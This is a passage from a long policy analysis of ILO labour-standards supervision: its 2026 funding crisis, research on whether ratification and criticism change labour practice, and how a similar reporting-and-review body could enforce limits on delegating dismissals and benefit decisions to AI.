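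The US government has not said it wants to leave the ILO. In January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from 66 international organizations, but officials named the ILO among the bodies where they wanted more influence to compete with China, according to PBS's *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations*.

The ILO could withhold a senior post in return. An American traditionally serves as a deputy director-general because the United States is the largest contributor, and in April 2026 the ILO appointed Sheng Li of the US labour department. It cancelled the appointment on 1 June over the unpaid dues. Le Poidevin and Farge's *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* cites diplomats who said that Washington had been asked for at least $50 million. The ILO denied having issued an ultimatum. It also publishes a running list of which members have paid, as IndustriALL's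 *ILO faces unprecedented financial crisis* (2026) notes, and so shames its debtors much as it shames governments that break Conventions. Neither step had produced a payment by mid-November.

The planned job cuts have changed several times. The figures below come from BusinessWorld, Boursorama's *Faute de cotisations des Etats-Unis, l'OIT annule la nomination d'un responsable américain*, ABC Color and RFJ's *Mobilisation inédite des employés de l'OIT face aux coupes* (2026).

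| Date | Posts at risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Up to 295, about 8% of staff, if the budget fell by a fifth |
| April 2026 | Up to about 350, as a last resort |
| August 2026 | 120, of which 73 permanent |
| November 2026 | 120 full-time equivalents approved: 86 occupied posts to go, plus 180 vacant ones |

The headline number has fallen, but the occupied and vacant posts in the last row total 266, close to the worst case of a year before. The staff union says that nearly 600 people have left since 2025. According to the ILO Staff Union's Section of Former Officials, the union also disputes the Governing Body's power to abolish permanent posts without the Conference's approval and is ready to support legal action.

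Reuters' *UN labour agency chief Houngbo wins second term* reported that Houngbo won his second term as Director-General on 16 November 2026 with 51 votes and five abstentions. The United States then owed about 70 per cent of all unpaid dues. Houngbo told reporters there was no need to panic, because several members had begun paying their 2027 dues early. He also said he would decide within about a month what to do with the vacant deputy's post if the United States still had not paid.

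### What the shortage has done to supervision

The regular parts of the ILO's supervisory system have kept working so far. The Committee of Experts met as usual in December 2025. In June 2026 the Conference Committee completed all the cases on its agenda, according to an EU statement published by the European External Action Service.

The lack of money has affected work that needs new funding. In a November 2025 statement published by the EEAS, the EU complained that cost savings had kept the Commission of Inquiry on Nicaragua from starting, although its commissioners had been in place since June. The EU said parts of supervision were being "effectively de-prioritised" without anyone consulting the members. By March 2026 the Office had reduced the Commission's budget, but the draft decision still did not guarantee that the Commission would start work, so the EU backed an amendment from the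 employers' group to ensure that it would. In the Myanmar case, the Governing Body attached financing conditions to the new monitoring mechanism.

Governments such as Bangladesh's and Guatemala's avoided a Commission partly by accepting ILO help with reforms, and projects of that kind depend on voluntary contributions. The EU and its members usually provide about half of these contributions and expected to provide more than two thirds in 2025. If the money runs short, the Governing Body will be asking governments to carry out road maps without the advisers who were meant to help. One savings proposal would also worsen the conflict of interest in Doha, where Qatar already pays for the ILO's office, by moving some responsibilities for the Arab states there from Beirut.

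### Does the fear of exit soften supervision?

Nicaragua is a fairly clean test of whether the ILO backs down when a member threatens to leave. The Conference Committee had criticized its government in 2022, 2023 and 2024. On 27 February 2025 its foreign minister wrote to Houngbo that the country was leaving and that the decision was irrevocable, according to Canal 4's *Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores de Nicaragua anuncia su salida de la OIT* (2025). BSS's *Nicaragua quits two more international organizations* (2025) reported that Rosario Murillo, who governs with her husband, Daniel Ortega, said the ILO and the UN's migration agency did not fulfil the mission they were created for. Less than three weeks later the Governing Body had a revised paper on the complaint, the ILO's *Queja en la que se alega el incumplimiento por parte de Nicaragua* (2025), and at that session it set up the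 Commission. The ILO thus escalated after the threat, as it had kept its report on Poland after Poland gave notice.

But Nicaragua and Poland paid little, so losing them barely affected the ILO's budget. Nicaragua's withdrawal hurt people in the country. Better Work, a programme that had inspected and advised garment factories there since 2010, ended its factory operations after Nicaragua gave notice.

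The claim is more plausible for large contributors, but the evidence is thin. The Governing Body sent a Commission of Inquiry to West Germany in the 1980s, when the country was one of the largest contributors, and the Committee on Freedom of Association has repeatedly found against the United States. But the United States has ratified so few of the fundamental Conventions that the ILO has little to supervise there, and outsiders cannot count the complaints that delegates decided not to file. Qatar's case suggests that money can soften what the ILO says in public, though Qatar was paying for a programme, not threatening to leave.

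China is probably the country to watch. It is due to pay 20 per cent of the budget, which is about a quarter of what remains if the United States pays nothing, so the ILO now depends on China roughly as much as it depended on the United States in 1977. The Conference Committee and the Committee on Freedom of Association have both taken up cases against China in recent years. If such scrutiny faded over the next few years while independent reports of abuses continued, that would strongly support the suspicion that the ILO goes easier on members whose money it needs. If the Experts kept publishing observations on China and the employers' and workers' groups kept putting it on their list, that would count against the suspicion. Softening would be more likely in the Governing Body's handling of complaints, where governments hold half the votes, than in the work of the Experts, who don't answer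 to any government.

The better-supported finding for now is that unpaid dues weaken supervision without anyone intending it. US arrears helped delay the inquiry into the Ortega government by about a year, although the United States is one of that government's harshest critics. Nicaragua's membership is due to end in late February 2027, possibly before the Commission finishes its work. The Commission's findings would concern Conventions that still bind Nicaragua, but the government would no longer have a delegation at the Conference to answer for them.

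## Whether ratification and public criticism change labour practice

Poland, Myanmar and Qatar are well-known cases because something dramatic happened there, so they may not show what ILO supervision usually achieves. Researchers have compared many states over decades to find the usual effect. Some find that workers' rights improve after a state ratifies Conventions or after the ILO criticizes it, while others find no change or a decline. They disagree partly because states choose whether to ratify, and partly because most measures of workers' rights draw on the ILO's own criticism.

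### Why ratifiers look better

A government whose law and practice already meet a Convention gives up little by ratifying it. If such governments ratify more readily, ratifiers will treat workers better on average even if ratifying changes nothing. The invented figures below show how large this misleading gap can be among 100 countries, scored from 0 to 10 for respect for workers' rights, assuming the Convention has no effect.

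| | Countries that ratify | Their average score | Countries that do not | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong unions and courts | 40 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Weak unions and courts | 10 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| All countries | 50 | 7.2 | 50 | 4.8 |

Among countries with similar unions and courts, ratifiers and non-ratifiers score the same. Ratifiers as a whole score 2.4 points higher because most of them already had strong unions and courts.

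Governments also ratify for reasons unrelated to their own labour record. *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards* (Samwer, 2018) cites earlier work by Chau and Kanbur that identified a country's legal system and the behaviour of its peers as predictors of ratification. *Why do states commit to international labor standards?* (Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi, 2014), which studied ratifications from 1948 to 2009, also found that governments respond to what other governments ratify. Some ratify to keep trade benefits, as El Salvador did. If many of those governments treat workers badly, a raw comparison of countries that have and have not ratified could understate the effect of ratification.

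Researchers have three main ways of dealing with this. One is fixed effects, which compares each country with itself over time and so removes anything that stays constant, such as its legal tradition. Suppose a country with weak unions ratifies and its score rises from 4 to 6. The estimated effect of ratification is then 2 points, even if a new government both ratified the Convention and freed the union leaders its predecessor had jailed.

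Matching compares countries that ratified with countries that did not but had a similar income, political system and past record. If the ratifying countries' scores rose by 2 points while the others' rose from 4 to 5, the method credits ratification with only 1 point. But researchers can match countries only on what has been measured, and nobody measures how serious a government is about reform.

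An instrument is something that makes ratification easier or harder but affects workers in no other way. A constitution that requires a large parliamentary majority for treaties might qualify. Samwer reports that Peksen and Blanton's *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* (2017) used hurdles of this kind. But countries with demanding rules for treaties may also have stronger checks on government, which can protect unions directly. Samwer proposes foreign aid as an instrument, which is harder to accept because aid can pay for labour inspectors.

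### How a country gets a score

The studies all use a numerical score for how well each country treats its workers. The simplest comes from the CIRI human rights dataset, which rates each country 0, 1 or 2 for each year from 1981 to 2011. The score covers union rights, forced labour, child labour and basic working conditions. Its coders used a single source, the US State Department's annual human rights reports. Because the score has only three possible values, a real but limited reform may not change it.

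A more detailed index, which the ILO economist David Kucera devised and other researchers extended, covers only union rights and collective bargaining. Coders check whether reports by the State Department, the ILO or the international union confederation mention any of 37 kinds of violation, 21 in law and 16 in practice. Each kind has a weight. A general ban on unions counts for 10, and a rule that workers need official permission to join one counts for 1 (Ma 2025, *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*).

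*New labour rights indicators* (Kucera and Sari, 2019) expanded the method to 108 kinds of violation and nine sources, six of them from the ILO. Kucera and Sari asked 37 specialists to help set the weights, and 14 completed both rounds of the survey. In their worked example, a country with 24 violations gets 4.5 on a scale where 10 is worst. A country with a general ban on unions automatically gets a 10, because reports on such countries often omit lesser violations. The UN's official labour rights indicator for the Sustainable Development Goals is now based on this method.

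Countries get better scores on measures of this kind when violations go unreported. Kucera and Sari dropped 14 countries from their averages, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, because the scores were implausibly good. Few people there were in a position to report violations. The average score for practice worsened between 2000 and 2005, but Kucera and Sari think much of this may reflect more thorough reporting by the union confederation. That confederation, the ITUC (2014), has since built its own index, which rates countries from 1 to 5 using 97 indicators. The ITUC also files complaints against some of the governments it rates.

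The most serious problem arises when researchers use an index coded from ILO criticism to test whether ILO criticism works. Suppose a country has banned teachers' strikes for 20 years and then ratifies Convention No. 87. The Committee of Experts examines its law and objects to the ban, and the coders record a violation. The country's score gets worse, although nothing has changed for its teachers. If the Experts later drop the point, the score improves, whether or not teachers can now strike safely. Researchers using these scores could conclude that ratification harms workers and that criticism then helps them, even if teachers' ability to strike never changed.

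Labour Rights Indicators' *Coding rules* confirm that coders use the Experts' comments only for states that have ratified the Convention concerned. To offset this, Kucera and Sari also code the national laws of states that have not ratified. Their website lets users recalculate any score without the ILO sources, which helps only in part because the other sources also draw on ILO reports. Ma found that direct references to ILO reports in the State Department's reports on Cambodia more than quadrupled between 1995 and 2005, a period in which Cambodia ratified Conventions Nos 87 and 98. ILO criticism may therefore affect even the CIRI score.

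Outcomes measured independently of ILO reports provide a cleaner test. Bernhard Boockmann (2010) studied the minimum age Conventions using data on child labour and school attendance, and Ma counts his study among those that found little effect.

### What happens after ratification

Early research mostly compared countries at one point in time. The economist Dani Rodrik found in 1996 that labour costs were higher in countries that had ratified more Conventions, but the invented table illustrates why such a comparison can't show that ratifying raised those costs. The labour economist Robert Flanagan later concluded that ratification had little or no effect on actual working conditions. The main recent studies follow countries over time.

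| Study | Countries and years | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peksen and Blanton | Seven fundamental Conventions, 1981–2011 | Models ratification and workers' rights together | Ratification goes with worse rights |
| Samwer | 132 countries, 1981–2011 | Fixed effects | Rights worse by about 0.03 per Convention, on a scale of 0 to 2 |
| Ma, on ratification | 177 countries, 1985–2012 | Matching | Law improves for about four years, practice does not |
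| Ma, on complaints | Same | Fixed effects, yearly changes | Small gains in law and practice |
| *Compliance without coercion* | 1989–2011 | Statistical analysis of responses to ILO reports | Rights improve after reports, mainly in some kinds of state |

Peksen and Blanton suggest that the Conventions might "paradoxically serve to undercut" the rights they recognize. As Samwer describes their argument, governments gain the reputation and trade benefits of ratifying and then neglect the standards at home.

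Samwer's own estimate is negative but small, probably −0.0298 per Convention for the whole period. At that rate, ratifying all seven Conventions would lower a country's score by about a fifth of a point. The paper prints the figure as −0.298, but seven Conventions would then lower the score by more than the entire two-point scale. After the 1998 Declaration, the estimate is slightly worse, at −0.036. Samwer suggests two causes unrelated to the Declaration: governments in the former Soviet bloc had ratified quickly before they could adjust, and a financial crisis began soon afterwards.

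Samwer's results don't support the abstract's claim that Conventions can have positive effects in transition countries (those that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies). The estimate for workers' rights in those countries is positive but not statistically significant, and the estimate for practice remains negative.

These two studies are better evidence that ratification brought no visible improvement than that it did harm. Some governments may use ratification as cover for repression, but ratification also attracts scrutiny, which puts more violations on record. The State Department's standards have also changed over the years, so Samwer added a time trend.

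Ma's study is more informative because it separates law from practice. It concentrates on 23 states that ratified both Conventions Nos 87 and 98 during the period, matching each with states that had not ratified both but had a similar economy, political system and record on labour rights. The ratifying states' laws improved by the equivalent of ending a rule that keeps industrial workers out of unions, but their practice did not measurably change.

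The legal gain also seems to fade. From the fourth year the estimate is still positive but no longer distinguishable from zero. Ma attributes this to a ceiling on how far a state can improve its labour code, but a ceiling would stop the gap between the two groups from growing without closing it. Some governments may have reversed their reforms, or the comparison states may have caught up. With only 23 cases, the later estimates may also be too imprecise to show a gain that is still there.

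A state that ratifies a convention promises to follow it and also comes under the supervision of the Committee of Experts. Ma uses ratification as a stand-in for exposure to the Experts' reports, so we can't tell from the results whether the promise or the supervision improved the law.

Cambodia shows how hard it is to separate the effect of ratification from other causes. In 1999 it agreed to a textile deal that offered larger quotas for exports to the United States in return for compliance with labour standards, and it ratified both Conventions the same year. Ma compared Cambodia with a weighted mix of states that had ratified neither. Over the next few years, Cambodia's score for law rose well above that of the comparison group, but its score for practice did not. The ILO itself had drafted two of the new decrees. Ma argues that trade pressure alone can't explain the change, because Canada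 and Mexico made no similar progress after joining the North American trade agreement of 1994. But that agreement did not reward better labour law with larger quotas, so it is weak evidence of what Cambodia would have done for the quotas alone.

Conventions may also influence states that never ratify them, for example if a government copies its neighbour's maternity law. Son (2023) raises this question for the maternity Conventions in *Do international treaties have an impact only on ratifying States?* To the extent that this happens, comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers understates a Convention's effect.

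### What happens after criticism

In 2000 the political scientist Edward Weisband described the ILO as a system that works through benchmarks, shame and learning. The main statistical test of whether its criticism works is *Compliance without coercion* (Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg, 2021), which found that respect for labour rights improved soon after ILO reporting, that the gains lasted, and that repeated reports could bring further improvement. The effect was clearest for severe restrictions. *Reporting Matters* (2020), a chapter in a book on international rankings, gives almost the same results, but it appears to be an earlier version of the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

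Reporting had stronger effects in states that were democratic, had more resources and had more labour organizations outside government. This fits the idea that reports work when people in the country can use them and the government has the means to respond. Dependence on the world economy made no difference, which is some evidence against the view that governments respond mainly because they fear losing trade and investment.

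Adding active shaming to the reports made no difference either. Perhaps the June hearings add little to what the Experts have already written, or the governments called to them are the hardest to persuade.

The ILO criticizes governments when things are going badly, and a country in an unusually bad year will often look better the next year whatever the ILO does. Any study of criticism also has to account for this. The researchers report that their findings hold up under tests for how the ILO selects its targets and for existing trends, which makes this explanation less likely, though the index problem remains.

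Ma also examined the Committee on Freedom of Association, using data on more than 3,000 complaints and 8,000 reports. Each new report on a state preceded small gains the following year, of about 0.07 in its score for law and 0.11 in its score for practice. The average country faced about six complaints between 1985 and 2012. Ma calculates that their combined effect equals ending a requirement for official permission to join a union and stopping employers from making workers promise not to join one.

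Ma's explanation is that unions supply facts about practice that governments would leave out, whereas the Experts rely on what governments report. But unions and employers also send the Experts hundreds of comments a year, so the contrast is smaller than Ma suggests. A union complaint, however, starts a case about specific people. After the killings in Beijing in June 1989, international unions complained about China, which had ratified neither Convention. By 1992 the government had supplied the names of more than 100 detained labour activists and the charges against them. Human rights groups and foreign governments then used the list to press for releases, but China still has no independent unions.

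Ma also reran the analysis after removing from the index every violation that only ILO documents mentioned. The gains shrank, and the gain in practice was only weakly significant. This is the most useful check in any of these studies because it suggests that the index problem explains some of the apparent effect but probably not all of it.

Evidence from factories avoids the problem, because assessors visit them. Better Work's *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (2025) draws on 5,330 assessments in seven countries between 2015 and 2020. Publishing results on some standards improved factories' compliance with those standards and with some others. The effect was stronger where local media scrutinized violations, while general transparency by the big buyers made no significant difference. A factory that may lose orders is easier to embarrass than a government, so the size of the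 effect probably doesn't carry over to states.

### Courts, unions and elections

Unlike the ILO, national courts can issue orders that a government or company has to obey. In 1999 Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered a public company in Medellín to take back 209 workers it had dismissed over a strike. The Committee on Freedom of Association had recommended reinstatement, and the court treated the recommendation as binding.

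Courts more often use ILO findings to interpret their own law. In 2002 South Africa's Constitutional Court relied partly on the views of the ILO's committees when it held that a minority union could strike for recognition of its shop stewards. In 2015 Canada's Supreme Court drew on Convention No. 87 and the committees' views when it struck down a Saskatchewan law that limited strikes by public employees. The court reversed its earlier view that the constitution did not protect strikes.

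These rulings show that the ILO's work can change the outcome of a case, but they are successes that lawyers remember, and there is no reliable count of the cases in which someone cited a Convention and lost. If enforcement outside the ILO matters as much as Menashe suggests, studies that track only the ILO's own procedures will also miss part of its influence.

Unions use the Experts' comments in politics as well as in court. In 2010 Sweden restricted strikes against foreign companies that send workers there temporarily, after a ruling by the EU's highest court. The Experts criticized the restrictions, and the presidents of LO and TCO, two of the country's largest union confederations, publicly urged the government to do as the ILO asked. Parliament loosened the restrictions in 2017. By then the Social Democrats, who are close to LO, had been in office for nearly three years, and a European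 human rights committee had also found against the law. The Social Democrats' election probably mattered more than the Experts' criticism.

Statistical studies handle changes of government poorly. Ma matched countries on a democracy score, among other variables, but not on whether a new leader had taken office. Uzbekistan recalled teachers from the cotton fields in 2017 after a change of president, without becoming a democracy, so a model of this kind could easily attribute the recall to something other than the new president.

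Ma calculates that a missing factor would have to explain more than 36 per cent of the remaining variation to account for the effect of complaints on law, and more than 47 per cent to account for the effect on practice. Those thresholds look far too high for estimates this imprecise. A rough calculation from the published results puts them at 5 to 7 per cent, and a change of government could plausibly explain that much.

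### How firmly the numbers support each explanation

The evidence on public criticism is moderately good for written reports and weak for hearings. Reports and complaints seem to be followed by modest improvements, mostly where unions and other groups are free to use them. It is less certain that the Experts' reports improve practice, because *Compliance without coercion* does not separate practice from law, and when Ma separated them, only the law improved. There is some evidence that practice changes after union complaints, but it comes from one unpublished paper and weakens when the ILO's own documents are removed from the index.

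The statistical evidence is weakest on the effect of ILO advice and funding. Samwer's comparison of the years before and after 1998 also picks up everything else that changed in the world after 1998, and the finding that richer states respond better to reports shows only that a state's resources matter. The recent budget crisis may allow a better test. The ILO closed projects in 2025 because American money stopped, not because of how the countries concerned treated their workers. If someone measures labour practice over the next few years in those countries and in similar ones that kept their projects, the comparison would show whether the help had been making a difference.

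Domestic politics is the explanation with the broadest support, though no study has measured how much of the effect it accounts for. Statistical studies find stronger effects in democracies and where labour groups are active, and the histories of individual countries suggest the same. But much of this evidence compares different kinds of state, and democracies differ from autocracies in many ways besides having free unions. The evidence that ILO criticism works better with domestic allies is therefore stronger than the evidence that those allies would have failed without it.

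## What a reporting-and-review body could do for limits on delegating decisions to AI

A delegation limit requires a human to make a given decision, or to be able to review it, instead of leaving it to an AI system. The ILO adopted a weak one in June 2026, in Convention No. 193 on platform work. No state has had to report on it yet, so the ILO's older cases are the best guide to how such limits would work under a body with no power to punish.

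### Why a state or company might not keep a limit alone

Suppose two parcel companies compete on price. One has a manager read the file before dismissing a driver, while the other saves managers' time by leaving dismissals to software. The first company has higher costs and so a reason to copy its rival, even if the software does exactly what its owner wants. A ministry that ends benefits automatically also saves on staff, and the finance minister will see the saving before anyone has counted the errors.

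Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, that need weakens, and ordinary people lose influence. This can happen even if each decision to delegate is sensible for whoever makes it and no AI system disobeys anyone.

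The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about competition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they expect companies to keep control of AI because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. One of their examples is self-driving cars, where accidents badly damaged some companies while a more careful rival grew.

The two views differ partly on whom a mistake harms. A passenger can choose a safer taxi company, but a dismissed driver is not the company's customer, and a benefit claimant can't switch to another ministry. Competition is therefore a weak check on mistaken dismissals and benefit cut-offs, and the case for a common rule is stronger there than for decisions whose errors drive customers away.

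A common rule can also fail if companies move decisions outside its scope. According to *Breathing new life into organized labor* (2026), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, the ILO's floor for labour standards generally worked for about three decades after the Second World War, mostly for formal employees in industrialized countries. Subcontracting, labour agencies and, most recently, platform work then separated companies from their obligations to the people who work for them. A limit on delegation that bound only the direct employer would face the same problem, because a contractor's software could make the decision instead.

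### What Convention No. 193 requires

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) deals with automated decisions mainly in four articles. Under Article 13, platforms must tell workers (before they start) and their representatives about automated systems that monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it, and how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work. Article 14 requires states to ensure that platforms use these systems responsibly and in line with the ILO's fundamental principles on matters such as union rights and discrimination.

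Article 15 comes closest to limiting delegation. On request, a worker can get a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. They can also get a review, "as appropriate", if the decision withholds money due to them, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. Article 17 prohibits suspensions and terminations on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

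The article requires platforms to have "appropriate human involvement", but it does not require a human to make the original decision, or expressly require one to carry out the review. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that the phrase must mean a person who can examine the facts, hear the worker's side and reverse the outcome. Otherwise, running the same software again on the same data would count as a review. The argument is persuasive, but De Stefano, a law professor, advised the workers' group during the negotiations, and employers may well read the phrase more loosely.

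If they do, the drafting history won't help much. De Stefano notes that the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled Articles 14, 15 and 17 in private, with the committee's chair present, so there is little public record of what they meant.

If a driver starts getting fewer trips, the platform may have to explain whether cancellations, ratings or suspected fraud played a part, but the driver has no clear right to a review. De Stefano reads "suspension" in Article 17 broadly enough to include hidden downgrading of an account. If the same reading applied to Article 15, the driver could also demand a review.

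### Who is left out

The Convention covers both employees and self-employed platform workers, whether they work online or on the street. It defines intermediaries and requires states to divide responsibility between them and the platforms, which partly addresses the subcontracting problem. But a state may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where there are "special problems of a substantial nature", provided it first consults the organizations concerned and justifies the exclusion in its first report. The right to explanation and review can also vary with employment status, which gives platforms another reason to misclassify workers as self-employed. In comments to Le Poidevin, Lena Simet of Human Rights Watch urged governments to close this gap.

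The Convention does not cover workers in ordinary companies, although software helps to manage many of them. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. Ninety per cent of the American managers, and on average 79 per cent of those in the European countries, worked in companies that used at least one tool for tasks such as allocating work or monitoring staff. Nearly two thirds of managers who used such tools had at least one concern about their trustworthiness. The survey does not show how many of the tools make decisions by themselves.

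European law covers some of these workers. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may be able to avoid it by adding a person to the process, even one who mostly follows the software. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither law gives every worker the explanation followed by review in Convention No. 193, so Wolters Kluwer's article suggests the Convention as a benchmark for other workplaces. The Convention also doesn't cover someone who loses a welfare benefit.

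### When the Convention could take effect

No ratification had been reported by late November 2026. In Mauritius, union leaders met the labour minister in September to press for one, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Tribune Online's *ITUC-Africa, NLC, TUC, GIZ push for Nigeria’s ratification of ILO C193* describes a similar campaign in Nigeria. In Argentina, only the national government can ratify, but El Suburbano Digital's *La Provincia ratifica el compromiso para regular el trabajo en plataformas* reports that the province of Buenos Aires has drafted a law on platform work in line with the Convention, and that the province's labour minister accused the national government of favouring precarious work.

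If two states ratified in December 2026, the Convention would bind them 12 months later, from December 2027. By normal ILO practice, their first reports would be due by 1 September 2028, and the Committee of Experts could comment that December. If the second state ratified in January 2027 instead, the first comment would probably be delayed until December 2029.

The Experts usually answer a first report with a direct request, so a public hearing would come even later. Further reports would normally follow every six years.

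### Reporting schemes for AI

Two other schemes already include reporting on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and non-member states can also join. In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has collected reports on the code since February 2025.

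| | Convention No. 193 | Council of Europe convention | Hiroshima Process reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | States that ratify | States that join | Companies and others that volunteer |
| Subject | Platforms' automated management of workers | AI in public bodies, and in private ones by means each state chooses | How developers manage the risks of their own AI |
| Who examines the reports | Independent jurists, then a tripartite committee | A conference of the member governments | No body rules on them; the OECD publishes the answers |
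| Who can complain | Unions, employers' bodies, other ratifying states | No procedure for outside groups | Nobody |

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is stronger than EU data protection law in one respect. It requires states to give people enough information to contest decisions that AI has made or "substantially informed", so a decision is still covered if a human signs it. Its supervision is weaker than the ILO's because governments examine one another. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. A state has two years after joining to send its first report, so one that joined in 2026 could wait until 2028.

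About 20 organizations took part in the first round of Hiroshima reports, among them OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Their answers are useful for comparing how developers test their models, but they don't show whether a ministry official read a file before stopping someone's benefit. Companies can also choose not to answer, whereas the ILO at least lists the governments that owe it a report.

### Testing an invented rule

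A stricter rule could allow only a human to decide to dismiss a worker or end a person's welfare benefit. In a hypothetical state that has ratified this rule, the benefits agency uses an AI system that proposes ending 240,000 benefits a year, and 40 officers approve or reject the proposals. Over 200 working days, each officer handles 30 files a day, which allows 14 minutes per file in a seven-hour day.

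These numbers and the ones in the table are all assumptions. In the table, 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong and officers never reject a correct one. The table compares careful officers, who spot 80 per cent of the errors, with officers who approve nearly everything and spot 10 per cent.

| Assumed case | Careful officers | Officers who approve nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 12,000 | 12,000 |
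| Wrong proposals stopped | 9,600 | 1,200 |
| People wrongly cut off | 2,400 | 10,800 |
| Share of all proposals rejected | 4% | 0.5% |
| Statement in the state's report | A human decided every case | A human decided every case |

The state's routine report would show an examiner in Geneva that the state had passed no law, had exempted small benefits, or employed only two officers for 240,000 files. But the report alone would not reveal officers who approve nearly everything.

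Asking for the rejection rate would help less than it seems, because a low rate could mean either good software or bad checking. If the software improved until only 0.5 per cent of its proposals were wrong, careful officers would reject 0.4 per cent of them, almost the same share as careless officers would reject with the worse software.

A better test is to put invented files into the queue. If the agency added 100 made-up claims over the year, each with a plainly wrong proposal from the software, careful officers would stop about 80 of them and careless officers about 10, a gap far too large to be chance. The test would take about 23 hours of officers' time, and no real person would lose money. Governments could give the result on the reporting form. A dishonest government could invent this result too, so someone outside the agency would need to write the files and count the answers.

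Comments from outside groups could explain the poor checking. The officers' union might report that managers expect 30 files a day and ask for written reasons only when an officer rejects a proposal, so approving is always quicker. Groups that advise claimants might collect hundreds of identical letters. These comments would miss people who didn't know that software was involved, and a country without independent unions or charities would produce few comments. Requiring every letter to name the officer and disclose the software's role would help with claimants' lack of knowledge, but not with the lack of independent groups.

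A complaint could settle what the rule means. Suppose an advice group complains on behalf of 60 people whose files contained proof that they were entitled to the benefit. The body hearing the complaint could find that officers don't "decide" anything if they lack the time, information or authority to refuse. That ruling would matter to everyone in the queue, but 60 cases would not show that 10,800 people had been affected. A ruling might also take years, as in many ILO cases. Someone without an income can't wait that long, so the rule should require payments to continue until a human has dealt with the person's objection.

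A public review could then put the test results to the government. The government might promise to double the number of officers, which would give each file 28 minutes. Repeating the test with invented files the next year would show whether checking had improved. Review would work less well if the government refused to repeat the test or renamed its cut-offs "temporary suspensions". Uzbek officials did something similar when they had employees sign statements that they had picked cotton voluntarily.

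Dismissals would be harder to supervise than benefit decisions because thousands of employers hold the files. An employer could let software rank the staff and have a manager sign the list, or it could cut someone's shifts until they resign. Labour inspectors could examine a sample of dismissals, but they would rarely learn whether the manager had read the file before signing.

Researchers could question managers indirectly, as the ILO did with Uzbek cotton pickers. They could ask managers how many statements on a short list were true of them, and include "I signed a dismissal this year without reading the file" for only half of the group. With 1,000 managers, by a rough calculation, the estimated share who had done so would typically be off by about six percentage points. That error would be acceptable if half of managers sign unread files, but too large for the estimate to be useful if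 2 per cent do.

### Five design choices, judged by the ILO's record

Governments would first have to agree on who may complain. States seldom accuse each other at the ILO, and most of the pressure has come from unions and employers. A body for delegation limits should accept complaints from these groups and also from organizations of benefit claimants, which have no seat at the ILO. It probably should not take individual cases. The invented agency alone would produce 10,800 possible complaints a year, while the Committee on Freedom of Association gets about 50 and already has a backlog. Individuals would need to go to a national court or appeals body.

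If the new body heard complaints against states that had not ratified, as the ILO does on union rights, governments could not escape all scrutiny by staying out. But it would have nothing like the ILO Constitution's commitment to freedom of association to justify this, so it should begin with ratifying states. It would also need to protect officers who report on their own agency. In Myanmar, people who reported forced labour went to prison until the ILO obtained a promise against retaliation.

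The second choice is who interprets the rule. The dispute over whether Convention No. 87 protects strikes lasted for decades, and the Conference lost a year of hearings to it before the World Court answered the basic question. "Appropriate human involvement" could cause a similar dispute. The treaty should therefore define when a person has made a decision, for instance by requiring that they have seen the evidence, have time to weigh it and can refuse without penalty. It should also create a tribunal with a deadline, because ILO members never set up the one their Constitution allows.

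If the treaty set a precise test, such as ten minutes per file, officers might leave each file open for ten minutes and then approve it. A detailed text may also attract fewer ratifications. It would be better to put the three conditions in the treaty and let the supervisory body choose the tests. The members would vote on any new test that employers or governments dispute.

An AI body could have better access to the systems it reviews than the ILO, whose investigators had to examine Myanmar and Poland from outside, because automated decisions leave records that can be sent abroad. The treaty could require each agency to send the reviewers a digital fingerprint of its decision log every month. This is a short code computed from the log, and it no longer matches if anyone alters an entry. The reviewers could later choose 200 cases at random, ask for the files and check them against the code.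 They would see no personal data before then.

These checks would not catch decisions that nobody logged, or a log that was false from the start. States would also have to accept the checks when they ratify, not case by case, and some would stay out for that reason. Uzbekistan and Qatar admitted the ILO when they wanted something, such as loans or an end to a complaint. States are more likely to grant access if they get a benefit in return, such as other members accepting their AI systems without testing them again.

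The fourth choice is who pays. Qatar financed the ILO's work on Qatar's reforms, and critics accused the ILO of staying quiet during the World Cup. Unpaid American dues helped delay the inquiry into Nicaragua. The record supports compulsory dues from all members, a reserve that the body can spend only on investigations, and a ban on payments from a state or company to the people examining it. A limit on any single member's share, say 10 per cent, would make one government's refusal to pay less damaging, though it would shrink the budget unless other members paid more. AI companies might offer money, which governments could collect as a general levy so that no company could withdraw its share in protest.

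The last choice is what happens when a government refuses to comply. In the Belarusian case, the ILO took nineteen years to move from a Commission's report to Article 33, and then each member decided for itself what to do. It would be better if the main consequence did not depend on other governments. The treaty could require states to treat any dismissal or benefit cut-off as void unless a human decided it. Without a human decision, the worker would stay on the payroll or the claimant would keep the benefit, and the employer or agency would need to keep proof that a human had decided. This relies on national courts, so it would do little where courts obey the government.

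For those states, the body could at least act without their cooperation. Since 2017, the ILO's Experts have examined some countries that had not sent a first report, and the body should likewise publish a finding on a government that boycotts a hearing. Trade partners might then use the finding, as the EU did with the ILO's report on Belarus, but a government may accept the economic loss, as Belarus did.

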